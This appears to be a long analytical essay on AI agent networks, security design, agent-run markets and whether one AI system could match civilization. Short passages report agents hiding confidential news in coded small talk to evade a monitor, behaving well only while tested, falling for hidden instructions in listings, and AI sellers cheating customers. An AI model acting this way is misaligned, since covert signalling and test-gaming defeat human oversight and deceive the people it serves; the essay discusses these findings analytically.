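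A group could gain general ability without any improvement in its members. Suppose a job has ten steps, and each of ten agents succeeds 99 percent of the time at its own specialty and 50 percent of the time at anything else. An agent working alone finishes the job correctly about 0.2 percent of the time. If each agent does the step it is best at, the group succeeds about 90 percent of the time, provided that every handover between agents goes well. If each of the nine handovers fails 10 percent of the time, the group's success rate falls to 35 percent. Cutting the handover failure rate to 1 percent raises it to 83 percent.

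Testing the ten agents separately before and after that last change would show no difference. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) warns that every agent might therefore pass its own safety audit while the group has abilities that no audit examined.

The hypothesis is less convincing as a forecast of where general ability will appear first. Single models now have such broad abilities that each member of a patchwork may already be good at most of the steps in a task. The concern about testing still applies, because even very able agents can do more together than alone.

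*Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how such a change could happen. Agents that share a codebase or a limited supply of computing power get in each other's way when they all do the same thing, so they gain by taking different roles. Communication errors make this specialization harder. In the model, specialization appears abruptly when communication improves past a threshold, and an operator can cross that threshold just by improving how messages travel between the agents. With crude agents, the model supports a coder and a reviewer but not a full organization. The result is theoretical, and real systems may not have such a sharp threshold.

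## Rules meant to let humans and AI systems cooperate safely

AI agents can do more together than separately only if they hand work to each other, and whoever receives the work may misuse it. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson propose limiting the damage with rules borrowed from secure software and constitutional government.

*Uphold Voluntarism: Digital Defense*, the book's chapter on computer security, describes civilization as a network of entities that make requests of one another. For example, a woman asks a courier to deliver a birthday present to her father. The courier's software requests the address from a database, which calls another program to sort some records. The woman doesn't need to know how the courier plans a route or explain why she is sending a present. The chapter argues that markets and large programs both combine specialized knowledge in this way. If so, rules that make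 requests between programs safe may also help with requests between people and AIs.

### The package and the house keys

The woman could give the courier her house keys and let him fetch the present himself, but then he could take anything else in the house. Handing him the present is safer. The principle of least privilege, which the chapter calls least authority, holds that whoever receives a request should get just enough power to carry it out.

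Most computers break this rule. A program usually runs with all the permissions of the person who started it, so a sorting program could delete every file its user owns. The proposed alternative is an "object-capability" system, where a permission works like a ticket. A program can use only what it holds a ticket for, and it can pass a ticket on when it delegates part of the job.

Suppose a computer has 20 programs and 50 files. If every program can reach every file, there are 1,000 pairs in which a program could damage a file. If each program can reach only the two files it needs, there are 40. The proposal would apply the same restriction between machines, between the programs on each machine and between the parts of each program. By the proposal's own account, old software limits the benefit, since a secure system can isolate an old program but can't fix faults inside it.

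The book's model is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can reach. It was the first general-purpose kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* dates that proof to 2009. According to the book, a team of professional attackers later made no progress toward finding a flaw they could exploit. The kernel enforces a few fixed rules that let programs with different jobs work together, without telling them what to do. The book argues that institutions do the same for people.

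### Security against a smarter attacker

A program with a well-hidden bug is safe until someone clever enough finds it. A superhuman AI might find bugs that no person could, and repeating a successful software attack on another victim takes almost no effort. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson therefore want defenses that have no flaws to find. In chess, even a superintelligence could not checkmate with a lone king, because the rules allow no such position. A correct proof about a kernel gives the same kind of protection.

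Peterson and colleagues describe their approach as "independent of the intelligence of the agent". This is true only of what the proof covers, and the proof assumes the hardware works as described. A manufacturer could have built in a back door, perhaps on a government's orders. An attacker can also trick a person into handing over a permission, and a more intelligent attacker would probably be better at that.

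Getting these principles adopted is also hard, because companies have spent trillions of dollars on software that doesn't follow them. A small company has little reason to switch because attackers prefer bigger targets, and once it grows, it can afford to manage break-ins without fixing their cause. The authors hope that secure systems will develop alongside the old ones and eventually replace them, as personal computers replaced mainframes.

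A commenter in the online discussion *How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk* doubts that partial progress on security would help much, because a very capable AI would attack whatever remained unprotected. Another replies that layers of defense can stop an attacker who has broken into one program from taking over the whole machine. This is a good argument for protecting any one network, but a hospital with perfect software still needs electricity, and the power company may have neglected its own security.

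### Madison's problem

James Madison wrote in 1788 that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary". Because they are not, he argued, a government must be able to control the people it governs and must also be made to control itself. Foresight Institute's chapter on AI suggests that Madison in effect saw large institutions as superintelligences and was terrified that their values would not match those of ordinary people.

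The US Constitution was designed to work even if officials weren't virtuous. It gave each office limited powers and set the offices against each other. Congress can pass a bill, the president can veto it, two thirds of each house can override the veto, and a court can still strike the law down. This makes government slow, but the three authors consider that acceptable because the main aim was to prevent tyranny, not to serve everyone perfectly. A company could treat AI systems similarly by letting one write software, a second review it and a third decide whether to install it.

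The value of such checks depends on how different the checkers are. Senators and presidents have rival ambitions and cannot copy themselves, but AI reviewers may be copies of one model with the same blind spots. If three reviewers each miss 10 percent of harmful changes and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1 percent will get past all three. If the reviewers are copies, all three may miss the same 10 percent.

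The Constitution also shows that checks and balances mostly protect people who have a place in the system. Slavery continued under it for more than seventy years, and enslaved people couldn't vote or hold office and had almost no access to the courts. The analogy is therefore a good argument for dividing power among AIs, but it doesn't show that humans would keep a share of that power.

### Hiring an agent to buy a bicycle

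Anyone who asks an AI agent to do something faces a small version of Madison's problem. Economists call it the principal-agent problem. The agent may have different goals from the person it works for (the principal), and it often has more information. In 2016 Miller and Bill Tulloh sorted the remedies into six techniques, which Peterson and colleagues apply to AI. Suppose Alice wants an agent to buy her a used bicycle for at most $100.

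| Technique | What Alice does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Chooses an agent with a good record | The record may come from easier jobs |
| Inspect | Has an expert test the agent | The tests may miss the situation that matters |
| Allow | Gives it a payment code worth $100, not her bank password | It can still waste the $100 |
| Explain | Says that the bicycle must fit her and have working brakes | She forgets that she has to carry it upstairs |
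| Reward | Lets it keep a fifth of whatever it doesn't spend | A seller may offer it more |
| Monitor | Checks the bicycle and the price, and posts a review | Some faults take months to appear |

The techniques work best in combination. Suppose a seller would accept $40 for a suitable bicycle. The payment code limits Alice's loss, but the agent could still pay $100 and split the extra $60 with the seller. The agent would earn a $12 reward for paying only $40, but the seller could offer a larger bribe. If Alice would discover the overcharge, however, and her bad review would cost the agent $50 in future business, the agent would lose $62 by cheating, which is more than the $60 the seller could offer.

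Of the six techniques, only limiting what the agent can do works however clever the agent is, and only if the software enforcing the limit is sound. A cleverer agent may recognize a test and behave well until it ends, and it may also be better at hiding what it does. Foresight Institute's chapter describes an experiment by Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues in which an AI had bad inside news about Microsoft that it was not supposed to reveal. It mentioned clouds on the horizon, and a second AI inferred the news from that remark. A person monitoring the conversation would have seen only small talk.

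The chapter also notes that contracts between people never cover everything, and that shame and fear of a bad reputation fill many of the gaps. An AI agent may feel no shame, so the chapter suggests open source agents as a partial substitute, because others can check in advance how they will act. For example, Alice's agent could release her half of a project automatically when Bob's half arrives, and Bob could verify this before starting work. This is practical for short programs with clear rules, but far harder for a large neural network, whose code reveals little about what it will do.

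### Cheaper bargaining

Even when agents are honest, many worthwhile deals never happen because of transaction costs, the costs of finding partners, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing and everyone's rights were clear, people could negotiate efficient solutions to harms such as noise and smoke.

Suppose a workshop's noise bothers 100 households, each of which would pay $5 to be rid of it, and soundproofing costs $300. Together, the households value quiet at $500, so a deal could produce a gain of $200. But if negotiating costs each household $3 worth of time, the total cost of $300 exceeds the gain. If AI agents can negotiate for 10 cents per household, the cost is $10 and a gain of $190 remains. Cheaper negotiation could thus let some outsiders harmed by a trade take part in the deal.

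Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, based a hopeful vision on this in a personal essay, *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025). Personal AI agents would bargain on people's behalf and help them resolve conflicts without a central planner. According to Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world*, the essay helped inspire a live experiment, supported by the Foresight Institute, in which attendees' agents are to arrange meetings and negotiate community decisions.

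Economists have examined the idea more cautiously. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to reduce the cost of searching, communicating and making contracts. In a presentation of the work, Horton and colleagues say that many transaction costs are labor costs, which AI could lower radically. They also suggest that people may not want to hand over every errand, citing the writer Kurt Vonnegut, who enjoyed going out to buy an envelope.

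Making transactions easier can create new problems. If applying for a job takes no effort, 1,000 job seekers may each have an agent apply for the same 1,000 jobs, and employers will receive a million applications, a problem Shahidi and colleagues call congestion. They also expect some sellers to make prices harder to compare, and they leave open whether people would be better off overall. Users may also not know whom their agent serves. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* points out that someone pleased with a purchase cannot tell whether the agent had an incentive to promote sponsored products.

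Even when bargaining is easy, each household still has a reason to understate what quiet is worth to it, as with the flood barrier. The parties also need to know their rights before they bargain, and here those rights determine who pays whom. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, an essay that favors such bargaining, acknowledges that Coase's theorem alone does not address fairness.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev and other researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, proposes designing markets for AI agents before they emerge unplanned. Designers would have to choose how closely to connect these markets to the human economy, since a crash in an isolated market would harm people less. The researchers also consider giving every user's agent the same starting budget, so that rich users could not outbid everyone else for scarce resources. However, agents with equal budgets could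 still differ in bargaining ability, and experiments suggest that this difference matters.

### What happened when agents traded

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft. In the larger version, 100 AI agents shopped on behalf of imaginary customers and 300 represented businesses such as Mexican restaurants. A customer might want a particular dish and outdoor seating, and an order missing either one was worth nothing to them. The customer's agent had to meet all the requirements at the lowest price, and could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay.

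When the search tool supplied the three best matches, the best models came close to the highest possible total benefit for customers. They did worse with a realistic search tool, though the leading models still did better than choosing the cheapest restaurant that served the right food. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4 percent with OpenAI's GPT-4o and by 65 percent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

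The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time and hardly ever choosing the third. This gave fast businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In such a market, a restaurant gains more by answering quickly than by cooking better or charging less, and prices stop conveying dispersed knowledge in the way Hayek described. Some models were also misled by false claims of awards or by hidden instructions in a restaurant's description, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tricks. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may avoid many of these mistakes.

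Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees told an AI model in short interviews what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got a budget of $100. AI agents then traded for them without further human involvement. In the run whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One person's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, but participants were broadly satisfied, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service.

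Anthropic ran the market three more times. In two of the four runs, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so the stronger agent's advantage was roughly 12 or 13 percent of the price on each trade. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, while Opus sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65.

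The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice, and they rated their deals as fair as everyone else did. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. If all 28 had tossed a coin, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. The sample is too small to show that people never notice, but it gives little reason to expect customers to abandon a weak agent on their own.

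A much larger experiment complicates the finding that stronger agents win. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew the demand for a product, the seller did not, and they had to agree on a quantity and a payment. More capable models created more value. The strongest achieved 98.9 percent of the possible total gain before subtracting the cost of delay, compared with 91 percent for the weakest.

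How that gain was split depended more on the company that made the model. When models negotiated against copies of themselves, buyers received an average of 40 percent of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. Despite its ability, Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27 percent when it sold to other companies' models. Among models from the same company, though, the stronger one usually did better, as in Project Deal.

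Instructions mattered even more. Liang and Xu told each agent how much to care about delay, and this setting accounted for 90 percent of the variation in how the agents split the gain. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect, probably because a tough tone doesn't change what an agent will accept, while an instruction about delay does. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) also links patience to better terms. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded slowly as a seller and got 72.6 percent of the gain when it made a deal, but it failed to reach a deal more often than the other sellers.

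The most troubling result for the argument about consent is that the weakest group of models in Liang and Xu's experiment accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle group and zero for the strongest. People are supposed to benefit from voluntary exchange because they refuse deals that would hurt them, but a weak agent may fail to refuse on their behalf. A simple program that checks each contract for a loss before anyone signs could prevent many of these mistakes, but it would not secure a fair share of the gain.

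*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies for differences in ability between AI agents. One, which it credits to Krier, is to give everyone a basic agent. The other is to let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Both would help with small purchases, but a tenant with only one possible landlord cannot avoid that landlord's agent, even if it is better than the tenant's own. The paper adds that agents might also reduce an existing inequality by weakening online platforms' power over their users.

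Rules that work for people may not work for AI agents. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied markets where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs, as a car mechanic does. Such markets work much better among people when customers can verify which repair they got, but this made no consistent difference among AI agents. In many cases, AI sellers instructed to pursue their own interest cheated almost every time, while other instructions could nearly eliminate cheating. Customers still usually did better than in experiments with people, because competition pushed prices down.

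No one has yet shown that markets mixing people and AI systems protect the people in them. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) reports simulations in which designing a market's rules together beat tuning them separately in 37 of 40 cases. But it reports that an apparent benefit for the people in mixed markets did not replicate, and that the tests have not yet involved real people.

### Who enforces the rules

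A market also needs someone to settle disputes. An underpaid human worker, for example, might go to court. In *Diagon* (2026), a simulated labor market, AI agents could hire each other or do all their own work. Hiring produced 1.58 times as much value per completed task, after computing costs, and left the agents' wealth more equal. But employers underpaid for 14 percent of the work that was objectively good enough, partly because they were bad at judging work of middling quality.

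According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), existing technical standards let an AI agent reach a resource, pay for it and prove its identity, but none determines who gets the resource when many agents want it. Auctions could do that, provided someone runs them and enforces the results.

A reader of Krier's essay argued in a comment on Cosmos Institute's site that someone with a more powerful agent could deceive the payment system and then bribe the official sent to investigate. Giving the enforcer more power than any agent would solve this, but it would bring back Madison's question of who controls the enforcer. Peterson and colleagues' network of monitors is one answer, but people would have to trust its design.

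Miller, Peterson and their co-author themselves describe cases in which officials got around legal limits. In the book's preface, they recall that the US government used secret letters to demand private emails from Google and forbade the company to tell anyone. They also cite Operation Choke Point, in which regulators pressed banks to stop serving certain lawful businesses. Another of their examples is Thinthread, a National Security Agency surveillance program that kept people's data encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. The agency canceled it shortly before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and eventually adopted a similar system without those protections.

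The authors conclude from such cases that safeguards should rest on encryption and decentralized design, so that officials have no central store of data to seize. This is sensible for email but helps less with land, food or electricity, which people with enough force can take without breaking any encryption.

In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling, the court had no army to enforce it, and President Andrew Jackson did not make the state comply. In 1835 federal officials signed a treaty with a small Cherokee faction that agreed to give up the land, although the Cherokee government rejected the treaty. Soldiers began forcing the rest of the nation out under the treaty in 1838, and thousands died.

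## Whether one system could match the whole network

Rules and contracts protect people partly because everyone needs somebody else's work. The owner of a system that could do everything the network does would not need anyone else's work, so the argument depends heavily on the fourth premise, that no single system can match civilization. Economists have argued since 1920 about an older version of this premise, which compared the network with a government planning board.

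### The calculation debate

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist government could not plan production rationally. He granted that the planners might mean well and know exactly which consumer goods people wanted, but they would still have to choose how to make those goods. A builder can often use more steel to save labor, or more labor to save steel, and the right choice depends on what the steel and the labor could do elsewhere. Mises thought that only market prices could show this, and that steel mills and machine tools would have no market prices if the state owned them all.

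The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself. It would only have to lower the price of anything that piled up in its warehouses and raise the price of anything that ran short. Hayek answered that no board could gather the scattered facts that people act on, but many economists thought Lange had won. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) describes how that judgment changed as the Soviet economy failed. In 1990 Robert Heilbroner, a prominent socialist economist, conceded that "Mises was right".

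In an essay published in 1967, after his death, Lange called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and wrote that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. The Soviet Union never tested this. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, the computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a national network for economic planning in 1962, which worried the CIA enough to create a task force, but the Soviet government balked at the cost.

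AI has reopened the debate. Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, predicted in 2016 that big data would make a planned economy possible. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) suggested that AI may have changed the terms of Hayek's argument, even if Hayek was right about the economy of his own time.

### Computing the plan

The oldest objection to planning is that it requires solving too many equations. Dapprich and Greenwood (2024), in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*, make a good case that computers can solve them. They build on linear programming, a method for finding the best plan within fixed limits, which Leonid Kantorovich applied to Soviet planning. The method also produces "shadow prices". If one more ton of steel would let the economy make goods worth $300 more, the shadow price of steel is $300, so a factory manager who can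 save a ton for $200 should do it. A computed plan can therefore supply the kind of information that Mises thought only markets could.

With a standard method, the time needed to calculate a plan grows roughly with the cube of the number of products. Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist who favors planning, has tested a method whose time grows only a little faster than the number of products. If both methods took a thousandth of a second to plan for 1,000 products, then for 200 million products the standard method would take about 250,000 years and the faster one about nine minutes. Cockshott projects that a supercomputer could plan five years of production for 200 million products in 22 minutes. But he has calculated plans only for small test economies, and Dapprich and Greenwood acknowledge that plans detailed enough to direct individual firms would be much harder to compute.

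Markets face the same computational problem. In 2009 Xi Chen and colleagues proved that finding prices at which supply equals demand for every good can be as hard as any problem in a large class for which no fast general method was known. The computer scientist Kamal Jain concluded that if a laptop cannot find such prices, the market cannot find them either. A defender of markets can answer that markets only need to get close to these prices, but a planner also needs only an approximate solution.

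*Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) distinguishes information from computation. The information for a collective decision is almost always spread over many people, but a central body can often do the calculating, as an election commission does when it counts votes. This suggests that any special weakness of a single system lies in its ability to gather that information.

### Knowledge that appears only in use

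Boettke, Candela and Truitt base much of their case on tacit knowledge, a term from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi for what people can do but cannot fully explain, such as riding a bicycle. If a farmer cannot put her knowledge of a field into words, she cannot send it to a planner. The argument also has supporters in the AI industry. The economics blog Cafe Hayek (2026) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines, which cites Hayek to argue against centralized intelligence on the grounds that productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting".

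But machines can sometimes learn a skill by watching people, without an explanation. Polanyi thought that no amount of schooling in the theory of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill, and cars now drive themselves. The Cosmos Institute essay accepts this example but argues that business is different. A bank manager who senses that a borrower is hiding something is interpreting a person she knows, and she will suffer if she is wrong. That may be harder to learn than driving, but the claim that machines will fail at it is a prediction, and driving shows that such predictions can be wrong.

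Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, analyze what happens when machines can capture local knowledge. In their example, the manager of a café learns what the neighborhood likes to eat. As long as this knowledge stays in her head, she should own the café, because she then has more to gain from learning. Once software can record the knowledge and send it to headquarters, the benefits of coordinating all the cafés may matter more. In their model, central ownership is certain to be better if

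λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

where N is the number of cafés and K is how many of them headquarters can keep track of. Coordination makes a manager's efforts λ times as productive, and α is the share of her uncoordinated contribution that she could achieve without headquarters. Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of only 10, coordination has to make the managers' efforts about 12 times as productive to guarantee that central ownership is better. If it can keep track of all 100, a factor of 1.21 is enough. AI raises K, so it favors headquarters even where the knowledge was never tacit.

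Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this shift. In the 1980s a computer at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Between 1977 and 2007, the share of American retail held by single-shop businesses fell from about half to about a third. Some decisions would stay local even in an economy run by machines, because signals take time to travel and rare situations produce little data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy.

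This is better evidence that firms will grow than that one firm could replace the rest. Davidson (2024) argues in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* that planning inside a company works only because there are markets outside it. Mrs. Fields could plan its baking by computer because other people's trading had already set flour prices and shop rents. A company that absorbed all its suppliers and rivals would have to find a substitute for those prices.

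Some knowledge does not exist anywhere until somebody takes a risk. Cosmos Institute's example is the Walkman, which Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched in 1979 although the company's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. People discovered they wanted one after it existed. Boettke and Candela argue in *On the feasibility of technosocialism* (2023) that better computation therefore cannot replace discovery through competition.

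The Walkman is an awkward example, because Morita got his way by overruling his own company, as a planner might. The market's advantage is that it contains many people like Morita. If 100 independent firms each have a 3 percent chance of backing a strange idea, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one will. A single system with the same judgment has a 3 percent chance, and making 100 identical copies of it may not help. It could set aside money for ideas that it expects to fail, but it would then have to deliberately imitate the variety that a market already has.

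Davidson goes further and argues that AI can have information but not this kind of knowledge, which comes from purposeful human action. That was reasonable for a program that looks for patterns in old sales figures, but it fits less well now that AI agents bargain, run experiments and see the results.

### Telling the planner the truth

Fernández-Villaverde (2020), in *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence*, shows how planning can fail even when the calculation is easy. His economics department has about 32 teachers, and someone with a spreadsheet can find the best timetable in a couple of hours. But the teachers don't tell the truth about their preferences. He might not much mind teaching a large course on a new subject, which the students would prefer, but he gets nothing for the extra work, so he asks for a small class on a familiar subject. If the department offered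 to pay him for the large course, he could exaggerate how much money he would need to accept it.

Watching people instead of asking them solves only part of the problem. A teacher who knows that the department is watching can pretend from the first day to dislike large classes. Data collected under one set of rules can also mislead once the rules change, a problem economists call the Lucas critique. An airline may know exactly how its customers respond to the price of a business-class seat, but if it changes who gets free upgrades, their response to that price will change.

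Fernández-Villaverde also argued that machine learning needs more data than exists for many policy questions. By his count, the United States had only 292 quarters of reliable figures for national output. This objection has weakened more than the others, because today's models already have general knowledge and need fewer examples of a specific problem.

Lying wastes gains in markets too. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own value for a good, and either might value it more, no system of voluntary trade can capture every possible gain without an outside subsidy. Each has a reason to bluff, so some good deals fail. If the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the best rules produce a trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least $25. Trade would benefit both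 sides half the time but happens only 28 percent of the time. The missed deals are the less valuable ones, so the loss is about 16 percent of the possible gain.

A planner who can force people to take part can avoid this loss, at least in theory. The theorem assumes that either side may walk away. Without that freedom, the planner can design payments that give both sides a reason to be honest, so the voluntary system is less efficient here because it is voluntary. The loss shrinks quickly as the number of traders grows, so it matters more for a snowboard or a timetable than for wheat.

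A superhuman system might not need honest reports from workers. If its own machines taught the courses, no professor's preferences would matter. It would need to find out what the students wanted to learn only if it meant to serve them. The planners in the calculation debate were trying to satisfy consumers, and much of the case against them is that this is hard to do. A system with other aims could outproduce civilization without solving that problem.

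### When everyone has the planner's tools

Boettke and colleagues add that a planner with AI would face an economy full of firms with AI. One planning computer might use more knowledge than any single firm, but they argue that all the firms together would always use more than the planner. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig raise a related difficulty: machines create new situations for other machines to deal with. A delivery company whose software reprices every parcel each minute in response to its rivals' software is much harder to plan around than one that changes its prices once a year.

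Whether this protects the network depends on who has the computing power. If 1,000 firms each have a thousandth as much as the planner, the planner has to anticipate rivals that together have as much as it does. If the planner has 99 times as much as everyone else combined, it can probably keep up with them. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a given AI system falls by a factor of at least four every year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. That would spread today's abilities widely, though the newest systems might still belong to a few owners.

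A planner can also simplify an economy, for instance by allowing only three models of car. Cosmos Institute argues that a plan would destroy the system the planner needed to model. This is a strong objection to planning for people's benefit, since they would lose the choices that made the economy hard to model. The objection would not apply to a system whose only goal was to obtain steel.

Planning and markets are hard to compare fairly. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, reports a simulation in which a planner had an average loss of about 0.10 on a scale of unmet needs and other harms, against 0.31 for a market. But he warns that the design favored the planner. The planner had data on which industries supplied which others, while the firms did not use this information, and about 41 percent of the industries in a typical simulated world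 had no firm at all. The simulation is mainly useful for showing which design flaws later simulations should avoid.

### Mathematics in 2026

Recent AI results are stronger evidence. In September 2026, as Live Science reported, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. The work took 88 hours, or 880,000 agent-hours, which is about as many hours as 440 people work in a year.

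On October 6 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent were full solutions and another 27 percent settled special cases. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, and the model made no progress on roughly nine in ten, but no one had solved any of them before. Each result took an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, without thousands of agents, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000.

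In November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) then counted how many of the 100 open problems mentioned most in papers had been resolved in the previous six months, during this wave of AI results. There were 32, more than from 1992 to 2025 and over 60 times the earlier average rate. Counterexamples made up only about a fifth of the AI results on the 300 most-mentioned problems, slightly less than their share of human results, so AI's success was not limited to finding them.

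These results refute a strong version of the fourth premise, which holds that one company's system can never match the accumulated work of a whole field. Mathematicians had studied these problems for decades, with every advantage that civilization gives specialists. Even DeepMind's test for a superintelligence requires only about ten times the speed of a large group of experts.

Mathematics also suits machines unusually well. Its literature is mostly public, and a computer program can check a formal proof without risk to anyone. It also doesn't require local knowledge, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are half empty. Hayek's claim was about this kind of knowledge, not scientific knowledge, so a proof about fluid flow is no evidence against it.

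### Forecasting

Forecasting is a better test of scattered knowledge. Predicting next month's election result or oil price draws on many small facts held by different people, and prediction markets, where people bet on the outcomes, are designed to combine them. Researchers usually compare forecasters by their Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they gave an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

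In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues at Berkeley tested a language-model system on questions from forecasting sites and prediction markets. It scored 0.179, while the human crowds scored 0.149 (lower is better). In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that, on a different set of questions, the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, scored 0.081. The best models had already passed the general public, and the institute projected that they would match superforecasters around November 2026.

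Models have improved a lot since those tests, so any remaining human lead is weak support for the fourth premise. But Halawi and colleagues also found that combining their system's forecasts with the crowd's gave a slightly better score, 0.146, than the crowd's forecasts alone. The system's forecasts, though less accurate, contained information missing from the crowd's. This supports the idea that AI should join the network, at least while AI and people each contribute information the other lacks.

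An AI's lead over a prediction market may also disappear once someone bets on its forecasts. If the AI puts the chance of an event at 70 percent and the market puts it at 60 percent, the AI's owner can profit by betting, which pushes the market price up. The market then looks as accurate as the AI because its price reflects the AI's forecast. A fair comparison needs a market without AI traders, and such markets are becoming hard to find.

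### What the machines owe to everyone else

Defenders of the fourth premise can reply that these systems are themselves products of civilization, and the mathematics supports them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer reports finding a favorite trick of his, along with two papers based on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. People also prepared many of the questions. Thomas Bloom, for example, collected the open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős and worked out what the unclear ones should mean (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

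Credit for the Navier–Stokes proof is in dispute for a similar reason. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work.

People may still have to find uses for the results. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expects mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers would find some, unless society hands that work to AI as well.

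A system that learned from civilization may not always need it. Einstein learned from his teachers and then did what they could not. Civilization deserves some of the credit for both Einstein and OpenAI's agents, but a fair test would still compare the machine with a civilization that doesn't have it.

AI systems may also weaken the network they learned from. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), fears that good open problems are becoming scarce and that a mere rumor of someone's project can now set off a huge AI effort to finish it first. Mathematicians would then have a reason to stop sharing promising ideas. A field loses collective intelligence when its members keep their best ideas secret, even if each of them remains as able as before.

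The dependence on supply chains is more immediate. The most advanced chips need lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, each with more than 100,000 parts, including mirrors made in Germany. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips. Even a system that could prove theorems no mathematician can would need people to build its data center and keep it running by supplying electricity and replacing parts that fail, such as electrical transformers.

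"Matching civilization" can therefore mean three quite different achievements:

| Achievement | What it takes | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beating civilization in one field | Doing better than everyone in the field could without the system | AI has done this for much of the work of solving open problems in mathematics |
| Beating it in every field | Doing the same where tests are slow, expensive or impossible to repeat | No system has done this |
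| Doing without the rest of civilization | Running the mines, power stations and chip factories too | Every system still relies on outside people and firms |

Software is probably the easiest field to add to mathematics, because a program can test another program quickly. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Medicine is slower, because a trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years, however intelligent its designer. Civilization already has patients, farms and shops with which to test ideas, and a new system would need access to them.

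But a single system could outperform civilization in every field long before it could operate without it. The system's owner would then have a strong reason to keep the chip factories running, but not necessarily to keep people's participation voluntary. Many of the people who picked cotton were enslaved, even though the cotton mills depended completely on them.

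## Whether a large AI system must be decentralized inside

One could argue that any machine large enough to outperform civilization would itself be a kind of society. Evans and colleagues come close to saying this when they describe an AI agent that meets a hard problem, copies itself, gives each copy part of the work and combines the results. Foresight Institute's chapter on AI similarly argues that effective ordinary software doesn't resemble a central planner, because it consists of specialized pieces that make requests of each other.

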